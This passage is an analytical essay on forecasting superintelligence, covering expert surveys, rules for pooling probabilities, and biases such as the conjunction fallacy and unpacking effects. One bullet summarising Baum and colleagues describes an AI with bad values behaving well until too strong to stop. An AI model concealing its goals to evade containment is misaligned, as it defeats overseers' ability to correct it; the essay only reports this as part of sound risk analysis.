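| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The 75% depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of the replies. Weighting the four group medians equally gives 64%. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI, but the most cited researchers gave that a 50% chance.

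The questionnaire began by asking which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, partly to make people think about what it would take before they gave a date. Respondents could tick any number of the 17 options. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, and 33% left room for a catch-all by ticking "completely unknown" methods. Nearly half of the AGI group ticked whole brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did.

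Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. We would expect one if people had worked out their dates from the routes they considered promising. About 18% also ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two respondents said the chance of human-level AI existing would never reach 10%. At least some of the people who ticked that option either misread it or had not connected their answers.

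### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts, a research group, has run larger surveys since. Its October 2023 survey got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The two dates that the AI Futures Project contrasted, 2047 and 2116, come from this survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

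The earlier date is for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the later one is for machines that can do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Because an occupation consists of tasks, automating every task should automate every occupation too. Yet the 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

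Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap. The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not, but fear of disruption seems unlikely to account for such a large gap. Another difference looks more important. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Spelling out the cases of an event usually makes it seem more likely (the unpacking effect), but these cases were obstacles to full automation, so considering them may have made it seem further away.

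A third difference in how the question was asked also changed the estimated dates. Half the respondents chose a year for each of three fixed probabilities, and the others chose a probability for each of three fixed years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years.

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 or 30 years of machines being able to do every task. The medians were 10% and 60%. Combining the 60% with the 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 gives at least

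0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

for superintelligence by 2077, before adding the cases where human-level AI comes after 2047. If the date for occupations is the right one, the same sum gives 30% by 2146. The choice between two wordings therefore matters far more here than the sampling error of a survey with thousands of respondents.

The method of combining the answers adds the assumption that every respondent thinks human-level AI will eventually be feasible. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to three pairs of years and probabilities for each person, and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it can put human-level AI very far away, but it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that such AI will never be feasible.

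### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026.

The panel's definition of AGI is a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

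The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. The overall chance is about 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

The closest thing to a forecast of superintelligence in the same survey uses Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where the top level means a change comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching that level by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A superintelligence might well have that much impact eventually, but one built in 2038 might not have it by 2040.

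Surveying the same panel repeatedly can show whether people change their minds. The institute had asked 264 of the experts and superforecasters the same question nine months earlier. Since then, the average expected level on the ten-point scale had risen by 0.20 points among the experts and 0.39 among the superforecasters, so both groups expected a slightly bigger impact. In a survey that draws a new sample each time, such small shifts could easily come from differences between the samples.

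In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variance in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the experts agreed on one central estimate but stayed as unsure as before, the variance would halve, and the typical spread would shrink by only about 30%. Most of the forecasts fell far short of the superintelligence that leaders of AI companies warn about. The leaders may be exaggerating, or the experts may be too cautious, as they have been on some near-term questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the experts' median forecast for a hard programming benchmark in 2026 was 14%, but a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

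The institute at first misreported one of the panel's early results as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to actual progress, and the average answer was 23%. It corrected the wording after critics complained. The expected share of panelists can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower may think rapid progress has almost no chance of happening.

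*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is relevant to political permission, which nearly every route to superintelligence requires. But researchers may favour a slowdown and still expect companies and governments to carry on, so anyone eliciting forecasts would have to ask separately how likely a slowdown is.

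### Turning many numbers into one

Suppose two experts give superintelligence by 2035 a 1% chance and a 50% chance. The ordinary average is 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds is much lower. The odds for 1% are 1 to 99, and for 50% they are 1 to 1, so the pooled odds are

√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9%. The choice of rule hardly matters when experts roughly agree, but it matters enormously when one of them is close to zero.

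| The two forecasts | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 40% | 35% | 34.8% |
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% and 50% | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% and 50% | 25% | 0% |

The ordinary average is right if the experts are like rival models, exactly one of which is correct, and each is equally likely to be that one. It also keeps the probabilities of an event's parts adding up to the probability of the whole event. If both experts divide superintelligence by 2035 into cases where AI did most of the research beforehand and cases where people did, the averages for the two cases add up to the average for the event. Geometric means generally don't.

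The geometric mean is easier to defend if the experts have seen the same evidence and each misjudges its strength, with errors as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. Taking the geometric mean lets those errors cancel. It also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. One expert moves from 1% to 9% and the other from 50% to 91%, and the geometric mean of their new odds gives 50%. Updating their original pooled estimate of 9% also gives 50%.

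The ordinary average can pass this test if we treat the experts as rival models and reweight them after the discovery. With equal weights, averaging their new probabilities gives 50%, while updating the earlier average of 25.5% gives 77%. But the discovery was about five times as likely on the second expert's view as on the first's, so the second expert should now get 83% of the weight. The average of the new probabilities is then also 77%.

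Both ways of averaging give the wrong answer if the experts know different things. Suppose two experts start at 10%, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. Both averages are 30%, but someone who saw both pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds by about 3.9 twice and reach 62%. Some forecasters therefore push pooled estimates away from the middle. There is less reason to do this for superintelligence, because many of the forecasters are reading the same few reports about the same few companies.

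Many surveys report the median, which one extreme answer can hardly move and which can include people who answer "never". Müller and Bostrom's respondents had a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance, but the mean was 2081, and calculating it meant leaving out the seven people who ticked "never". However, multiplying the medians for a chain of steps can be misleading. Suppose three experts give one step 90%, 50% and 10%, and the next step 10%, 50% and 90%. Both medians are 50%, which suggests a 25% chance of completing both steps, but the experts' own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

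### Finding where experts disagree

A pooled estimate doesn't show why one expert said 1% and another 50%. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) tried to trace a disagreement between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to particular parts of a model. They mapped the two men's published arguments onto ASI-PATH, the fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence.

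In their simplified version of the tree, the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities. Bostrom and Goertzel differ on three:

- **Whether containment fails.** Bostrom thinks an AI with bad values might behave well until it is too strong to stop. Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first, because keeping up a web of lies is hard.
- **Whether people fail to give the AI safe goals.** Bostrom thinks human values are very hard to instil. Goertzel thinks they are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily so.
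- **Whether the AI fails to develop safe goals by itself.** Bostrom expects it to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, which might or might not suit us.

Baum and colleagues give each man's position a weight for each of these probabilities, take the weighted averages and multiply them. With invented numbers, suppose Bostrom's views imply 0.9 for all three, and Goertzel's imply 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 73% and 6%. Weighting the two positions equally at each step gives

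0.6 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.27.

If we average the final answers instead, we get 39%. The first calculation allows Bostrom to be right about containment while Goertzel is right about values, and the second assumes that one of them is right about everything. The correct estimate is probably between the two, because some facts about how AIs learn would support the same expert on several points.

The breakdown also shows that the disagreement about containment matters most. Replacing only Bostrom's number for containment with Goertzel's lowers the risk from 73% to 24%, while replacing only his number for the AI's own goals lowers it to 41%. So if these were their real numbers, evidence about whether weak AIs can deceive people would do the most to bring their estimates closer.

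Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 1, including the chance that superintelligence is possible and the chance that someone creates an AI that improves itself. Their example therefore can't be used to estimate how likely superintelligence is to arrive. The method is easy to extend to that question, though. Two experts who disagree about arrival could each estimate those two probabilities and see which one accounts for their disagreement.

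McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for future events that would change people's estimates of AI risk. In interviews, they asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would change that estimate a lot. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their own extinction estimates would change if it did or didn't happen.

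The idea also applies to superintelligence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2035 a 20% chance and considers two possible events.

| Event | Its chance | Superintelligence if it happens | If it doesn't | Expected change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI runs whole research projects alone by 2028 | 25% | 50% | 10% | 15 points |
| AI makes ten Nobel-level discoveries next month | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 1.4 points |

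The second event would be far more dramatic, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster can expect to learn very little by waiting for it. The interviewer can also use the table to check whether an expert's answers are consistent. In each row, the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities that the event does and doesn't happen, must average to 20%. If they don't, the expert has made a mistake, and the interviewer can ask which number to change.

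McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. But the best question scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible value, so knowing its answer would leave most of the uncertainty. The experts tended to value questions about AI capabilities and alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. If this holds more widely, the two groups could watch the same two years of AI progress and still disagree as much as before. But all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so it is hard to tell whether expertise or prior opinion explains the difference.

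In a pilot study closer to the present subject, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gave 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical results from tests of AI's research ability, and asked how fast progress would be if each came true. With forecasts like these, readers know in advance what a new test result ought to mean, which makes it harder to explain the result away.

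### Do the stated odds come from a model?

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they differ mainly on the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

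It is easier to pool these two numbers than to say where they came from. If we take Kokotajlo's as 50%, their ordinary average is 35%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 33%.

Kokotajlo gave his reasons in steps. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and says it could also happen in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then more likely than not accelerate a lot, and that the remaining limitations of AI will disappear fairly quickly. If automation before 2029 has an 80% chance, a large acceleration 75%, and the remaining limitations disappearing in time 85%, the product is 51%. If the chance of a large acceleration is only 60%, which is still "more likely than not", the product is 41%. So his reasons support a figure above 50% only if he is quite confident about every step.

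Unlike most people who state such odds, he also has a numerical model. But the model had not predicted METR's November estimate, and he and his co-authors then used other methods and their own judgement alongside it. His number is therefore only partly based on the model.

Erdil's main reason is that there isn't enough evidence to be confident in a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips. That supports a fairly low number, but it would support 10% or 30% about as well as 20%. In the conversation itself, he said 10–20% over the next three years. If we take the middle of that range and spread the chance evenly over time, the probability before 2029 is about 11%, roughly half the figure in Patel's summary. Someone conducting a formal elicitation would have asked him which estimate he meant.

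Their estimates still have some value, because people can weigh a lot of evidence well without being able to write down the calculation. Moving from 20% to 50% only multiplies the odds by four. A single strong piece of evidence could do that, so two careful people who read METR's report differently might end up this far apart.

An interviewer could learn more by asking both men for their probabilities on the assumption that AI has fully automated AI research by the end of 2027. If Erdil's probability rose to 60%, the disagreement would mostly be about when automation arrives. If it rose only to 25%, the disagreement would be about how much automated researchers can achieve without more chips, as Erdil's own account suggests. The interviewer could then ask both how likely it is that each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

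## How lists and stories distort judgements of probability

Breaking Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts into parts could change the forecasts as well as explain them, because the probability people give to an event depends partly on how the event is described. Psychologists have studied this effect since the early 1970s, mostly with questions about marbles, illnesses and car engines. Several of their experiments closely resemble writing a scenario or listing the routes to superintelligence.

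### When a story seems likelier than its ending

A detailed version of an event can never be more probable than the event itself. People who judge it to be more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman, who named the conjunction fallacy, tested forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. Students similarly gave 2.2% to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a California earthquake that caused such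 a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman think the causal link is responsible. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the question paired the heart attack with the age of a different, unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the mistake. They suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that AI automates AI research by 2030, and a 0.6 chance that superintelligence follows by 2032 if it does. The chance of both is 0.18, but someone reading a story in which one leads to the other may have the 0.6 in mind.

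Details seem to raise judgements of probability most when readers wouldn't have thought of them. In another experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling by how likely they were. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The theft of OpenBrain's model in *AI 2027* could work in the same way, because it explains a race in a way that many readers had not considered.

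Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a page on the forum LessWrong, counts this as a strength, because nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". But it also means no forecaster contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded some forecasters of a cause that the others forgot, in which case 0.14% was too low and the detail was useful. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the heart-attack question, where every student saw both statements together.

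### Judging chains and alternatives by feel

Farnam Street's *Mental Model* repeats a test from a textbook by Max Bazerman, in which people rank three events by how likely they are:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time
- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red

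The most common ranking puts seven reds in a row first and at least one red in seven tries last. The correct order is the reverse, since the chance is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷) for at least one red in seven tries, 50% for the single draw, and 48% (0.9⁷) for seven reds in a row. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from the chance of red on each draw, which is 10% in the first case and 90% in the last, and don't adjust it enough.

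Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) offer a more specific theory in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*. In their theory, most people judge the probability of "A and B" by starting from the probability of the less likely event and adjusting it up or down almost at random. For "A or B", they start from the more likely event. The probability of the other event has no obvious effect on the estimate. If this is right, someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of success and new paradigms a 20% chance will estimate the chance that at least one succeeds at around 30%, although it is 44% if the two routes are independent.

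In the marble test, people know the chance of each draw and combine the chances by intuition, whereas in a ten-step estimate or a fault tree they guess the chance of each part and combine the guesses with arithmetic. This difference explains why the marble results seem to contradict the complaint that long lists of steps make estimates too low and long lists of routes make them too high.

| | Judging the whole by feel | Guessing each part, then calculating |
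| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps that must all happen | Tends to be too high | Can be too low (the multiple-stage fallacy) |
| Routes, any of which is enough | Tends to be too low | Can be too high (the reverse fallacy) |

The "too low" entry in the last column has the weakest evidence, mostly arguments and a few examples such as Silver's forecast. Experiments on lists are more directly relevant to the entry below it.

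### Causes of death

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. They suggested that the unpacking effect occurs because naming the cases of an event brings more of the evidence for it to mind.

In one of their studies, Stanford students judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. Those who judged "natural causes" as a single item gave it 58% on average. Those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave answers that added up to 73%.

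People can overestimate the probability of a listed item even when they have no reason to think it was listed for its importance. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. The digit was plainly arbitrary, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford showed the same effect when they judged the possible diagnoses of a woman in an emergency room.

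Unpacking can make an estimate more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the unpacked estimate of 73% was closer to the truth than 58%. But unpacking raises an estimate whether the original was too low or too high. If someone's probability of superintelligence rises after they read a list of routes to it, we can't tell from the rise alone which of their two figures is more accurate.

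Unpacking the alternatives to an event also lowers the event's judged probability, so listing the things that could stop superintelligence should bring the estimate down. The effect of unpacking is smaller when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. Bilgin and Brenner found in 2008 that it is also smaller for the near future than for the distant future, which suggests that unpacking affects forecasts for 2100 more than forecasts for 2028.

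Totals can also be too low. In 1999 Macchi and colleagues asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and asked others about the reverse. The two groups' average answers added up to less than 100%, perhaps because people who know little about either liquid find neither claim convincing. The same could happen with two opposing, unfamiliar claims about how AI will develop.

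### Missing branches

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied incomplete lists in 1978 and later described the work in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They gave students a fault tree showing why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a version without three of the named branches. If the second group had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems".

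| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shorter tree | What it should have been |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up what people with the full tree gave to the removed branches and to "other". The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" in the first case and 28% in the second. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved 41%, but this was still less than half, and only 29 of them took part.

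In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start at all. A forecaster who leaves routes off a list may therefore underestimate both the probability of the catch-all and the total probability of superintelligence. The abstract of *Fault trees* (1978) reports that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important, while adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects. By analogy, splitting "new paradigms" into three entries would probably raise the share of probability forecasters give it, but describing every route at greater length might change little.

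Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underrate the catch-all branch of a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may take the tree as a credible guide to what matters. Russo and Kolzow conclude that failing to think of causes is the general problem, and that unclear categories can make it worse. Both problems could affect estimates for Google DeepMind's four routes to superintelligence, because an unforeseen method is hard to imagine and the routes overlap.

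### The pull toward equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen propose an additional, simpler explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every item on a list an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Five studies support this, both for separate events and for ranges of numbers. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes eliciting probabilities, still showed it.

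A tendency to divide probability equally among the branches can't fully explain the fault-tree results. With four branches, an equal share would be 25%. The students gave "all other problems" 14.0% and 22.7%, which are below both that share and the right answer. They probably also failed to think of the missing causes.

We can write the pull toward equal shares as a formula. If *w* is the weight a person gives to equal shares,

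answer = *w* × (entries with superintelligence / all entries) + (1 − *w*) × belief.

Suppose a forecaster really believes there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2035, and *w* is 0.3. Three lists that cover exactly the same futures then produce different answers:

| The list | Entries with superintelligence | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence; four reasons it didn't arrive | 1 of 5 | 20% |
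| Superintelligence; no superintelligence | 1 of 2 | 29% |
| Four routes to superintelligence; no superintelligence | 4 of 5 | 38% |

Lists of dates work in the same way. People assign more probability to the next few years when a question offers 2027, 2028, 2029 and "2030 or later, or never" than when it offers "by 2030", "2031–2050", "2051–2100" and "later or never".

Ding and Feldman carefully replicated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's 2003 studies with 603 Americans. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that most scenarios again showed the bias. Of eleven measured effects, seven were in the original direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. A *w* of 0.3 could therefore be too high for many questions.

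Asking for a range doesn't remove the bias, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in people's lower and upper probabilities too. Trading for money doesn't remove it either. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study by Colin Camerer and colleagues in which 192 people in one experiment bet on financial, sporting and weather events, and the market prices also leaned toward equal probabilities for each outcome.

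### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades measuring the accuracy of political experts, tested scenarios in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Consultants recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, because imagining other futures should make people less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

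Before the scenario exercise, the experts' probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006). The experts had imagined Quebec leaving, then Alberta drifting toward the United States, and each story seemed plausible while they were thinking about it. They had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

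The specialists Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views, were affected most, though they were otherwise his best forecasters. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, dismissed the stranger stories and did less damage to their forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that more detail made the totals worse, and that stories about change inflated them more than stories in which things stayed the same. LeCompte calls the evidence that scenarios reduced accuracy limited, which is fair for an exercise with two subjects. But stories about superintelligence are about change and often very detailed, and open-minded people are the most likely to read them.

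Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 100% but leaves the distortion in place. Suppose an expert starts with 70% for Canada holding together and 30% for a break-up. After the exercise they still give 70% for holding together, but their break-up scenarios add up to 88%. The total of 158% matches Tetlock's result, though this split is invented. Dividing by 1.58 gives 44% and 56%, so the probability of a break-up has risen from 30% to 56% without any new evidence. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the proportions they had reached during the exercise.

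### When breaking a question into parts helps

Many decision aids assume that breaking a question into parts gives a better answer than guessing directly. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* examines when this is true, and warns that breaking a question down dogmatically, at the expense of simplicity, may work less well than unaided judgement.

In the best-known test, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong gave ten estimation problems to 280 people in 1994. Breaking a problem into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very uncertain about. For other problems it often made the answers worse.

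Errors in different parts can cancel out, which helps to explain both results. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, while each of three factors is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If those errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of only 2^√3, or about 3.3. If all three errors go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 2³, or 8, which is only slightly better than the direct guess. With ten factors, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 9 if the errors are independent and over 1,000 if they all go in the same direction. If the direct guess is typically wrong by only a factor of 2, using three factors makes the estimate worse even when their errors are independent.

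Breaking a question into parts helps when people know the parts better than the whole, when there are few parts, and when the errors aren't all in the same direction. For superintelligence, the supply of chips is a good part to separate out because people have data on it, but "someone finds a new paradigm" is a poor one because it is about as hard to judge as the original question. If a forecaster is reluctant to give any part a probability above 80%, the errors will tend to be in the same direction.

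Forecasting tournaments provide some more recent evidence. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project trained some of its forecasters for less than an hour a year. Collins says in *Better forecasting* that the scenario-based version of the training taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, examine their assumptions, consider the best and worst cases, and use decision trees. Tetlock told an Edge (2015) class that a training module of about an hour improved accuracy by about 10%.

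This suggests that people can think through scenarios without repeating the Canadian experts' mistake. But it is weak evidence for decomposition itself, because the training combined many kinds of advice. Tournament questions were also usually answered within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, which nobody can yet do with forecasts about superintelligence.

### One forecaster, two figures

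Suppose an interviewer asks a forecaster for the probability of superintelligence by 2040 and lists six steps. The supply of chips must keep growing, investors must keep paying, and governments must allow the work. AI must take over most AI research, progress must not stall after that, and everything must happen before the deadline. The forecaster thinks each step is fairly likely and gives it 70%. The product is

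0.7⁶ = 0.12.

A month later, another interviewer asks the same forecaster about routes. They give 15% each to scaling and new paradigms, 10% to collectives of agents, 20% to recursive improvement and 5% to anything else. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.51.

None of these numbers is extreme, and the forecaster has learned nothing in between, but one interviewer reports 12% and the other 51%.

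The two lists contradict each other. All the routes need chips, money and permission, but on the first list the chance of having all three was only 0.7³, or 34%. The forecaster may realise that they took all three for granted when judging the routes, and treated them as unrelated when judging the steps. If they now put the chance of all three at 60%, and accept the 51% as conditional on having all three, the answer becomes 0.6 × 0.51, or 31%.

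The forecaster should also question the fourth step. People might build a superintelligence without AI first taking over most of the research, so requiring that step excludes some futures that the second list counts.

### Corrections

Forecasters should write down a direct estimate before they read or write any scenarios, so that they can see how much the exercise changes it. If the estimate rises, they should be able to name the fact or argument responsible, such as the possibility that AI could design chips, which they hadn't considered before. Having just read a vivid story about that possibility is not a reason to revise the estimate.

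The next correction is to describe the ways to fail as fully as the ways to succeed, including who acts and why. For example, an analyst who lists four routes to superintelligence should also describe a deliberate slowdown, a shortage of chips or money, a technical obstacle, and progress that continues but misses the deadline.

Lists with equal numbers of entries still pull the answer toward 50%. With *w* at 0.3, a forecaster who believes there is a 5% chance of superintelligence by some date would answer 18.5%. So for a near deadline, when superintelligence may be very unlikely, starting with a single yes/no question is better, with the two lists used only to check for anything the forecaster forgot. A yes/no question also pulls the answer somewhat toward 50%, but it doesn't encourage the forecaster to imagine four separate successes.

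The probabilities also have to add up to 100%, which requires entries that can't overlap. A forecaster whose total is 140% should go back to the direct estimate, decide how much of the 100% belongs to superintelligence as a whole, and then divide that share among the routes. Dividing every entry by 1.4 would keep the inflated proportions. Picturing 100 possible futures and counting how many contain a superintelligence may help, since people make fewer of these mistakes with frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman saw this in their heart-attack problem when they asked about numbers of men instead of percentages.

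Finally, an interviewer can regroup the list and ask again. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, by Clemen and Canan Ulu, uses a model much like the formula above, in which a judgement mixes real support for an event with a bias toward giving each item an equal share. An interviewer can use the answers from two differently grouped lists to estimate this bias and remove it.

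Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence 20% when it is one entry of five, and 38% when it is four entries of five. The share of entries has risen by 0.6 and the answer by 0.18, so *w* is 0.18/0.6, or 0.3. Putting this back into the first answer gives

(0.20 − 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.20,

which was the forecaster's belief in the earlier example. The calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong for both lists and that nothing else changed the answer. If the longer list reminded the forecaster of a route they had really forgotten, some of the rise is a proper correction, and the formula would wrongly remove it. The interviewer should therefore ask what changed before doing the subtraction. It also helps to leave a few weeks between the two lists, or to give them to different people, because a forecaster who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it.

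## Unlisted routes, model error and the case against a single number

Even after all these corrections, the forecaster's list is still incomplete. The catch-all covers whatever the list leaves out. The car experiments showed that people usually give it too little probability, but not how much they should give it. A mechanic could check the share of "all other problems" against a garage's repair records, but there are no such records for superintelligence.

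### Routes and obstacles nobody has named

A critic who refutes every named route to superintelligence hasn't shown that it is impossible, because there may be routes nobody has thought of. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz calls overlooking such possibilities "ignoring surprise" and gives an example from physics. Safety reviewers at the Large Hadron Collider argued that no consistent theory allowed it to make a black hole that swallows the Earth, but they could have missed a theory that nobody had yet proposed. Likewise, an optimist who answers every named objection may have missed the obstacle that matters.

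Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, thinks scientists are usually in this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argues that they have repeatedly known of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, and that their successors found radically different theories that would have fitted it just as well. For example, Aristotle's account of motion gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's. Stanford concludes that our best current theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

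*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* shows what this does to the arithmetic of elimination. Suppose a forecaster asks which route will produce superintelligence first, if any does. They give recursive improvement 20%, four other named routes 15% each, and unnamed routes 20%. (All the figures for superintelligence in the examples below are invented too.) If evidence then rules out the four other named routes, recursive improvement rises only to

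0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5.

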